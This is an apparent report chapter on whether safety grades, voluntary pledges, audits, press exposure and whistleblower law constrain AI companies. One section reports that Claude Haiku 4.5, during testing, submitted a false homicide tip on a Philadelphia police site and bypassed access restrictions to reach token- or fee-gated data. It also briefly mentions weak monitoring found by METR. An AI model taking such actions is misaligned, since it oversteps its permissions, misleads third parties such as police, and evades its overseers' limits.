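The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on conduct as well as disclosure in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until June 3 and sent them a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

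| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping future systems under control if they match or exceed human abilities. The three leading companies got their worst grades in this area and their best grades for sharing information. The reviewers also noted that no company had run controlled trials of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that its model had been widely used inside the company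 before outsiders finished testing it.

Since the previous edition in December 2025, four companies' overall grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen. A one-step change means little, because the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer in the meantime. More importantly, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

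### Reviewers' discretion and the publisher's politics

Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. One may care most about a company's tests and another about its lobbying. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed that a company was mediocre or were split between high and low grades. Companies also can't calculate which changes would raise their grades.

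A fixed checklist has the opposite weakness, because a company can easily satisfy it without changing much else. In 2025 the transparency index gave companies model answers, and almost every IBM disclosure copied their format. An experienced reviewer can notice that a company has a well-written whistleblowing policy but also enforces agreements that stop former employees from criticising it, as the panel noticed with Meta. Discretion is probably right for judging conduct, but the institute should publish the spread of grades.

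A more serious concern is that the publisher, the Future of Life Institute, grades companies partly on whether they support its own campaign. In 2023 the institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement.

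Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several panel members share the institute's fears about advanced AI. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which belongs to the coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. She is well informed about OpenAI, but a company graded by someone in her position would call her an interested party.

These ties probably affect the level of the grades more than the order of the companies. A panel less worried about losing control of AI might have given Anthropic a B, but it is hard to see why it would have ranked xAI above Anthropic. The institute also does not seem to favour its donors, since xAI received an F even though its owner, Elon Musk, gave the institute $10 million in 2015.

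Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, since their customers add the safety controls themselves. The complaint has some merit because one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from people who retrain it, which is very difficult to do once those people have a copy. But Mistral had not published a safety framework, which a company can do even if it releases its models openly.

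The most basic limit on public grades is that graders without inside access cannot fully verify what companies report. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume companies' official reports were truthful and often could not tell whether a company had poor practices or had disclosed them poorly.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made the industry's best-known promise in September 2023, in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous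 AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

The pledge applied regardless of what competitors did, so it could require Anthropic to stop training while rivals continued, which is when stopping would hurt the company most. No outsider could enforce the pledge.

Anthropic (2026) removed the pledge in Version 3.0, released on February 24. Under the new policy, Anthropic will consider such a pause only if its competitors do the same, according to *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), which draws on an interview with Sabina Nong, the index's lead researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Most of its other main sections cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk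 reports and outside review of those reports.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive's explanation that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance.

The argument for this is reasonable. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the pause may make nobody safer. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. In the inequality, G was small while the dangerous thresholds were far away, and it grew as the models and the market grew. A company gives up little by making almost any pledge about a distant event, so the pledge was weak evidence of what Anthropic would do when the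 event came close.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so "broke" may be too strong legally, but it is fair in the ordinary sense because people had relied on the commitments when they compared Anthropic favourably with its rivals. The dispute also shows that a company that can amend its own promise never has to violate it.

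The episode is a good test of public grades because Anthropic changed its policy between two rounds of grading, in December 2025 and July 2026, and received a C+ overall and ranked first in both. The change removed a promise of restraint and added promises of disclosure. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse the change, but the institute also listed its new commitments to third-party audits among its achievements. Anthropic's grade might have been higher if it had kept the pledge, but a company that looked only at the ranking would conclude that dropping the pledge had done Anthropic almost no harm.

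The retreat drew almost no penalty, partly because the other leading companies did much the same. OpenAI attached similar conditions to its own commitments, and Krishan reports Nong's view that Google DeepMind and Meta abandoned theirs entirely. A company does not fall in a ranking when all its competitors retreat too. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they would support a coordinated slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal requires developers in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None defines what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

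### The White House promises of 2023

The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies three years before the White House accord of September 2026. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

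They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording, and searched each company's publications for evidence. Two researchers scored each indicator as met or not met. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, so the comparison is a little unfair to it. A low score also does not prove that a company did nothing, since most of the commitments did not require public disclosure.

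Many of the promises were too vague to check. The companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, without saying what would count as doing so. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents investigators from detecting some abuse. The two scorers at first agreed on only 76% of the indicators, compared with 89% in the 2025 transparency index. A company can easily argue that it has kept its word if trained researchers with a written rubric disagree on about a quarter of the answers.

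The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Several companies earned full marks because they made no models that generate either. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, and most companies scored zero. Some secrecy is sensible, since detailed accounts of a company's defences could help attackers. But at least one company had met each of the three indicators without apparent harm, so the others could have disclosed more.

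Scoring companies on a specific question seems to have drawn more information from them than their promise to the president did. In 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how they guard against theft of their models, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. The two studies cover different companies, so the figures do not measure a trend.

The study cannot show whether the promises changed what the companies did, because nobody measured their practices before they signed. OpenAI may have scored well because it kept its promises or because it had promised what it was already doing. The researchers recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they did differently as a result. They also want each commitment to specify its goal and the evidence that would show it had been met.

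Precise promises are much easier to track. *OpenAI Report Card* could check almost at once whether the OpenAI Foundation had added a separate director by its deadline, because the memorandum with California gave a number and a date.

### Companies that an audit named and companies it did not

Neither index has a comparison group, since both try to cover all the leading companies. The best available comparison comes from an older kind of AI. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products misclassified fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women.

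Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added products from two companies not named in the first audit, Amazon and the smaller Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
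| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. In 2018, the error rate of Amazon, which the audit had not named, was close to what Megvii's and IBM's had been before the audit named them. This is fairly strong evidence that public naming made companies fix a fault, and much stronger evidence than a company's own account of why it acted.

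The evidence that the audit led companies to improve their products has some gaps. Nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may also have improved, from an even worse start. Five companies are too few to rule out chance or other differences between them. Microsoft and IBM may have been working on the problem before they heard from the researchers, though the speed and size of their improvement suggest that the audit at least hurried them.

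The companies also had a commercial reason to do what the audit asked, since recognising more faces correctly would improve their products. The main cost was collecting better training data, and restricting sales would have cost them more. Amazon disputed the 2019 findings and kept offering its face-recognition service to police forces. It suspended police use in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and IBM left the general-purpose face-recognition business the same month. The audits had given the campaign against the technology evidence, but for two years that evidence had not been enough to stop the sales.

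Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that an audit of one narrow task may lead companies to fix their performance on that task and neglect others. A 2024 study by Lauren Kogen, described by Wang and colleagues, examined a ranking of technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. Kogen read internal documents of the group that published the ranking and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil-society groups. The ranking proved useful mainly because it gave social movements clear, newsworthy facts for their own campaigns. This supports the view that grades change company conduct indirectly, through pressure from people other than the grader.

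Researchers could repeat Raji and Buolamwini's design with today's AI companies. Ten of the 23 companies that the transparency team contacted in 2025 received no score. Comparing what those ten disclose over the next few years with what the 13 scored companies disclose would show more than another annual average. The comparison would need care because the two groups would also differ in other ways.

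### Disclosure without costly restraint

A sceptic can make a strong case that grades lead companies to publish more but not to give up anything they badly want. Companies at first answered the transparency researchers' questions, then stopped answering those that touched on lawsuits and competition. They wrote safety frameworks but removed the pledges that might have forced them to give up a model. No public evidence shows that a company has delayed a release, cancelled a contract or slowed its research because of a grade.

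Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, sees more progress. He told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that more than half the companies now answer it, whereas almost none did at first. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, a press release from the institute (Cumming, 2025), reports that five companies also answered for the previous edition. xAI has since dropped out. Answering a survey takes little effort and earns credit in the index, and Tegmark has an interest in believing that the survey matters. An example of a decision that those discussions changed, if he knows of one, would be far better evidence.

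A better defense of public grades is that disclosure gives other people leverage over companies. Once a company has published a risk threshold, its employees, customers and investors can see when it moves the threshold, and legislators can make publication mandatory. Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index influenced the disclosure rules in the European Union's AI Act. On this view, restraint should not be expected in the months after a grade appears, because other people have to use the leverage it gives them. This is plausible, and Kogen's findings support it, but it implies that grades do not restrain companies by themselves.

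Grades may also deter companies from dropping their pledges. Without any index, the four companies might have dropped theirs earlier or more quietly, and others might never have written a safety framework. But in the most direct known test, Anthropic, the company with the most to lose from a damaged reputation for safety, decided that it could withstand the criticism.

Graders could discourage companies from withdrawing promises. They could keep a dated record of every pledge, publish the exact wording whenever it changes, and cap the overall grade of any company that withdraws a promise before it comes due. The cap would apply even if every rival did the same, so companies could no longer retreat together without a penalty. Someone would have to maintain the record for years, though. When the institute drew on Stein-Perlman's website AI Lab Watch for the July index, the site, one of the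 more detailed attempts to track companies' safety practices, had not been updated since September 2025.

Even a well-kept record would cover only what companies publish and what others find out. The Future of Life Institute relied on investigative journalists to learn about practices that companies had not disclosed, and it could not grade practices that no reporter or employee had revealed.

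## Press investigations, leaks and whistleblowers

Company insiders know things that graders can't find in published policies, and some tell outsiders. A leak is an unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the motive. A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, such as a regulator, a director or a journalist.

### How exposure works

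Press exposure usually starts with an employee who has a document or a story to tell. A reporter checks the material, asks the company for comment and publishes. Users, staff or officials may then react, and the company either changes something or waits for the attention to pass. The process can fail at any stage, because the source is too frightened to talk, an editor fears a lawsuit or readers don't care.

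Reporters raise p, the chance of exposure, far more directly than graders do, and can have an effect before the story is published. Once a reporter sends questions, executives know exposure is almost certain but still have time to change what the story will say about their response.

Much news about AI companies repeats what the companies have already put on their websites, so it exposes nothing. This coverage does not change p, but it can raise q, the chance that somebody reacts, by informing people who would never read a company's blog. If a company announces a problem and its remedy on the same day, later coverage cannot have caused the remedy.

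### OpenAI's exit agreements

After several senior researchers left OpenAI in May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on May 17 one reason its former employees said so little. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Willison (2024) quotes Piper's report that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many of them, that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

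Sam Altman apologised the next day, writing that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision but should have. Piper published a second story on May 22, based on leaked documents. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes its main findings. In two cases, OpenAI had given people seven days to sign long, complicated papers, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one former employee declined and took legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and warned instead that it could prevent him from selling it. Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the equity terms. Altman could have learned of the provision from the documents he signed, but he may not have read them closely.

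OpenAI reversed its policy on May 23, six days after the first story. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also removed the ban on criticism from those papers and released most former employees from the ban. CNBC reported the following month that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike when it allowed share sales.

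OpenAI's release did not cover agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Senior people with lawyers are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they may also know the most. The release also left ordinary confidentiality duties in place.

This is strong evidence that the story constrained OpenAI. The leaked documents show what the company was doing before publication, and it did the opposite within a week. Altman said that OpenAI had already been changing its exit paperwork, which may be true, but milder terms for future leavers would not have required it to release people who had already signed the old ones. The change cost little money, since OpenAI had never used its power to cancel equity. But the company gave up a good deal of control over what former employees could say, which made later exposure more likely.

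### Meta's rules for chatbots and children

Horwitz's Reuters story *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (August 14, 2025) revealed the contents of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document told staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Horwitz found that the rules allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people and, if they added a disclaimer, to write false stories about living people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

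The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Meta had dismissed the newspaper's tests as manufactured. Meta could not dismiss its own rules that way, and it confirmed that the document containing them was authentic. A document is often stronger evidence than an observation of bad behaviour because it rules out the explanation that a user tricked the system or that a safeguard failed.

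Meta removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters sent it questions and before the story appeared, according to the company itself. This account is more credible than most corporate explanations because Meta would have looked better if it had found the mistake on its own. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and said they contradicted Meta's policies, but that is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them.

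Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had asked about. It also refused to share the revised document, so outsiders could not check the change it said it had made.

The day after the story, Senator Josh Hawley's office (2025) announced that a Senate subcommittee would investigate whether Meta's products harmed children and whether the company had misled the public about its safeguards. Four days later, Senator Schatz's office (2025) published a letter asking Meta, among other things, how its safety work on chatbots for children related to "time to market". This was a good question because it addressed G, the gain from releasing early.

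At the end of August, Meta announced further steps, which The Express Tribune describes as temporary. It began training its chatbots to direct teenagers to expert help instead of discussing subjects such as suicide and self-harm with them. It also limited teenagers to characters that promote education and creativity, according to The A.V. Club's *Meta chatbots will now avoid bringing up topics like suicide and self-harm*. Until then, they could also talk to sexualised characters with names such as "Step Mom". In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to all its AI characters while it prepared a new version.

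These later measures put more of Meta's business at risk than deleting a few paragraphs did, because teenagers who can't use a product may go elsewhere. The Reuters story clearly prompted the first change and probably contributed to the later ones. But the later ones are harder to attribute to it, because by January Meta was days away from a trial in New Mexico over the safety of children on its platforms, and bereaved parents were suing other chatbot companies.

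### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model indicated that it might know something about one of the cases. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website's system marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

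Philadelphia police did not know about the false homicide tip on their unsolved murder website until Anthropic told them on October 7, nearly twelve weeks later. Anthropic was then about to publish a report on this and other unintended behaviour, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on October 9. It describes four kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It had briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved.

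Reporters named one of the affected organisations and gave it a chance to respond, but they did not uncover any of this. Anthropic had withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, but the Philadelphia police spoke publicly about their own case and pointed out that unsolved murders involve grieving families. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

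Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The restriction applied only to Anthropic's own evaluations, not to customers who use Claude on the web. It has a real drawback, since a test on a copy of a website is less realistic. Coverage of the false tip did not cause the decision, because Anthropic had already made it by the time most reporters heard of the case. Earlier publicity may have contributed, since OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face had made every developer's tests a subject of news and given developers good reason to search their own records before somebody else did.

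Coverage like this may lead executives to search their companies' records less carefully, because a company gets headlines about false murder tips only if it looks for them and publishes the results. Reporters could reduce the problem by asking every other developer whether its models have done the same, and by reporting any refusals to answer.

### What companies do after a reported incident

Three well-known cases are weak evidence of how companies usually respond. Two 2025 studies examined much larger collections of incidents, which volunteers and editors had compiled mainly from news reports.

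Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, downloaded all 962 incidents and the 4,743 related reports from the AI Incident Database in March 2025. The database accepts submissions from the public, which editors review. The editors had started tagging responses two years earlier, defining a response as an official public statement by an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system. By the time of the download, they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents.

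The researchers read the reports on those 48 incidents and found that only five of the tagged reports met the definition. (One passage of the paper gives the total as 64 instead of 163, but five is a small share of either.) One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had started posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the other reports recorded the reactions of victims, campaigners and legislators, or a comment that a journalist or regulator had extracted from the company. Even in the five official statements, the companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned or would do differently.

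Richards and colleagues also found that having a known developer or operator did not make a response more likely. Organisations that had both built and operated the system accounted for 45% of all incidents but only 33% of those with a tagged response. Incidents where nobody knew who had built or operated the system made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Most of these cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude pictures of their classmates, for instance, parents organised and lawmakers proposed new offences. Because the tags mostly recorded public controversy, the comparison shows that people demand action when they have nobody to blame, not that anonymous developers are more accountable than known ones.

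The second study, *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), used a similar collection of incidents called AIAAIC and included all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024. The researchers developed categories of response from 200 incidents that had led to action beyond discussion, then used GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to apply the categories to the whole collection. On a sample that people had also coded, the model was right 87% of the time about what had happened and 79% of the time about who had done it.

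| What followed the incident | Incidents | Share | Who did it most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% | AI companies (489) |
| An investigation | 357 | 34% | Regulators and other public bodies (220) |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% | Affected users (84) |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% | AI companies (97) |
| A fine, criminal charge or other punishment | 114 | 11% | Regulators and other public bodies (101) |
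| A change to the system's design | 112 | 11% | AI companies (109) |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% | The general public (70) |
| A new law or policy | 79 | 7% | Regulators and other public bodies (54) |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% | AI companies (53) |
| An end to the product or feature | 47 | 4% | AI companies (39) |

The two studies seem to disagree about how often companies respond because they counted different things. Xiao and colleagues counted any public statement, including denials, excuses and attempts to blame the user. Richards and colleagues looked for statements that companies had volunteered. Together the results suggest that companies often comment when a reporter asks, but seldom volunteer a statement or follow up with anything that costs money.

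News organisations investigated only 77 of the 1,060 incidents, about 7%, although most of the collection came from news and other public sources. Regulators investigated almost three times as many. The results of journalists' investigations varied widely. The journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools, and the government began investigating the messaging service Telegram and made it illegal to possess or watch such material. ProPublica exposed a system for predicting violence that the consulting firm McKinsey had introduced at the Rikers Island jail in New York, but the jail kept using it.

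Both collections give a distorted picture of AI harm because they depend on the media. They omit incidents that no reporter noticed, and reporters prefer surprising or controversial stories. The AI Incident Database consists almost entirely of English-language reports, and a handful of people submitted hundreds of them. A few editors interested in policing can therefore make police technology look like a larger share of AI harm than it is.

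The studies may overstate how often companies respond to harm in general, because companies presumably respond more often to incidents in the news than to those that nobody reports. They could also understate it, since the coders would miss any fault that a company fixed quietly. Neither study could compare publicised incidents with similar unpublicised ones, so they cannot show how much difference publicity makes.

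### Measured effects in other industries

Economists have found better comparisons elsewhere. In a 2008 paper, Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales studied how Russian companies treated their shareholders between 1999 and 2002. Managers often abused outside investors, for example by moving assets out of the company or issuing cheap shares to insiders, and the courts offered little help. The investment fund Hermitage tried to shame the companies by taking the stories to the foreign press.

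The economists collected about a hundred alleged violations, counted the articles about each in British and American newspapers, and checked whether the company had reversed its decision. Each additional article in the Financial Times or the Wall Street Journal raised the chance of a reversal by about five percentage points.

A count of articles could mislead, because an outrageous abuse might attract reporters and also be harder for the company to sustain. The economists therefore used Hermitage's shareholdings at the start of the period. The fund had bought these shares before the violations took place, and it campaigned hardest over companies it owned, so its early holdings predicted which abuses the foreign papers would cover. The effect remained when the economists used only the coverage predicted by these holdings. The method is clever but imperfect, because Hermitage also sued companies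 and complained to officials, and its presence may have influenced managers in ways unrelated to newspapers.

According to the study, the coverage worked because the companies cared about their reputation among foreign investors and lenders, who read those papers, and because the stories pushed Russian regulators to act.

In 2022, Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter studied whether companies break more rules after a local newspaper closes. They compared changes in violations at listed companies' facilities in parts of the United States that had lost a newspaper with changes at facilities elsewhere. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and the penalties for them by 15.2%. The economists tested and rejected the explanation that a declining local economy had caused the increase, since it might both ruin newspapers and tempt companies to cut corners.

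The number of violations rose only slightly, but the much larger rise in penalties suggests that the offences became more serious. The figures may also understate the effect, because they include only detected violations, and a town without a newspaper probably has fewer people reporting offences to the authorities. This study is better evidence of deterrence than any single scandal, because it reflects misconduct that companies avoided while a local paper could still report it.

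Both findings come from settings where someone could punish the conduct that reporters exposed. American regulators already had rules on matters such as pollution and workplace safety, and Russian companies needed foreign capital. AI companies also care about investors and officials, so some of the effect should carry over, but much of what worries their employees breaks no rule.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

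Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies raised this problem in a June 4, 2024 open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed by name, accused the company of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes the remark from his interview with the New York Times.

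The letter asked companies to accept four principles. They would not use agreements or threats to equity to stop people from criticising them over risks. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would support open criticism by current and former staff, as long as it did not reveal trade secrets. And they would not retaliate against employees who went public with confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

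The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets an employee decide that the proper channels have failed, and an employee who is wrong may reveal something that helps a rival or a criminal. The signatories sensibly answered that companies could avoid most such disclosures by building channels that employees trust. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. In its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI was the only company it graded to have published such a policy in full, and that it had done so only after the press exposed its exit agreements.

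American law protects whistleblowers mostly when they report lawbreaking. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies to stop anyone from reporting possible securities violations to it. Whistleblower Network News argues that restrictive exit agreements are illegal under this rule. The argument would help an OpenAI employee who wanted to tell the SEC that the company had misled investors, but not one who wanted to tell a reporter that the company was cutting its safety tests short, which might be legal.

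California narrowed this gap with SB 53, which covers the most capable AI models and took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report activities by their company that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects reports that the company has violated SB 53. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and pass the reports to their directors and officers at least every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

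The protection for employees who report violations of SB 53 may be the more useful one. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who sees the company ignore its own framework can report a breach of the law without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. The company can still amend the framework, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but it must publish and explain the change.

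SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people and many dangers. They cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson or outside contractor with the same evidence has to rely on other laws. The dangers covered are catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The law protects disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with the authority to deal with the problem, but not disclosures to reporters.

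SB 53 would therefore not protect someone who gave a newspaper a document like Meta's chatbot rules, both because the recipient was a newspaper and because the harm, though serious, was not a catastrophe of that kind. The same goes for OpenAI's exit agreements and the false tip in Philadelphia. The law may still matter a great deal for the worst dangers, but it does not cover most of what the press has exposed so far.

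U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with members of both parties. As introduced, the bill would cover current and former employees and contractors at any AI company in the country. It would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 victims. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then sue, and companies could not make them waive that right. The bill would close most of the gap in protection for reports of dangerous but legal conduct, though it too covers reports to officials, Congress and managers, but not to the press.

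There are good reasons to protect disclosures to officials but not to reporters. An official can examine dangerous technical details without publishing them, and can check a mistaken allegation before it harms anyone. But the arrangement works only if the official acts. An attorney general may have no power to stop conduct that is dangerous but lawful, and the employee who reported it must then stay quiet or go to the press without protection.

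### Vivid faults and expensive ones

One objection to relying on the press is that it gets companies to fix what is vivid and easy to fix, and the three cases give this considerable support. OpenAI gave up a threat it had never carried out. Meta deleted the passages that would horrify parents and kept others that were merely offensive. The false murder tip made headlines although it had not reached any detective. METR's finding that month that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared was far more important, but much harder to turn into a story.

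Some of the coverage was scathing when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, but the company did not restore it. Doing so would have been expensive. The comparison isn't perfect, because Anthropic had announced the change itself and reporters had no secret to reveal. Still, the case suggests that embarrassment alone cannot outweigh a large G.

Defenders of the press reply that stories also have an indirect effect, by prompting people with more leverage to act. The Reuters story led to a Senate investigation within a day. Two nonprofit watchdogs used press coverage, along with legal documents and insiders' accounts, to compile "The OpenAI Files", a report calling for reforms at the company (Nolan, 2025). The Russian study also supports this view, since some of the effect there came through regulators.

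The reply is convincing but incomplete. Meta's conduct after August 2025 is the best illustration, because its measures became more expensive as senators, regulators and courts became involved. But the same sequence shows how much depended on those officials, who were acting on child safety, an issue on which American politicians of both parties agree. A story about a skipped test or an unread warning has no similar group of officials ready to act on it, so it is more likely to matter if an organisation already has the job of following it up.

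Reporters also find it hard to learn whether a promised change has lasted. Since Meta did not release its revised rules, outsiders would need another leak to learn what its staff now treat as acceptable. A newspaper could cheaply retest the chatbots every few months without a source. But to learn about changes inside a company, such as whether managers still pressure departing employees, it would need another employee willing to talk.

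## Norms of the scientific community

Scientists can often judge each other's work without the inside source that a newspaper usually needs, because they expect researchers to publish their methods along with their results. This expectation is a norm, a shared rule that scientists enforce on each other. When researchers break it, editors reject their papers, colleagues stop trusting them, potential partners decline to work with them, and departments hire someone else.

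These penalties hurt only people who need what their peers can withhold. A young biologist needs publications, a good reputation, collaborators and a job. An AI company can publish on its own website, and it usually has better computers and pays higher salaries than any university. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index found that about 71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, up from 41% in 2011. In 2023, industry produced 51 notable machine-learning models and academia produced 15.

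Researchers outside an AI company still have some influence over it, mostly through reputation and hiring. The company has to recruit researchers, many of whom care what their former colleagues think, and it benefits when respected outsiders confirm that a result is important.

### The Asilomar moratorium

The usual model for scientific self-restraint is how biologists handled recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, in the 1970s. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions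 matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

No scientist is known to have broken the moratorium, although the field was highly competitive. Berg had already put off an experiment of his own. This is good evidence of constraint, because researchers gave up work they had planned and wanted to do.

Conditions for the pause were unusually favourable. Several of the people who asked for it were doing the experiments themselves, and many researchers depended on the same public funder, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded, so the norm lacked a funder's backing for only about two years. The guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, though many said they followed them.

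### Early attempts in AI

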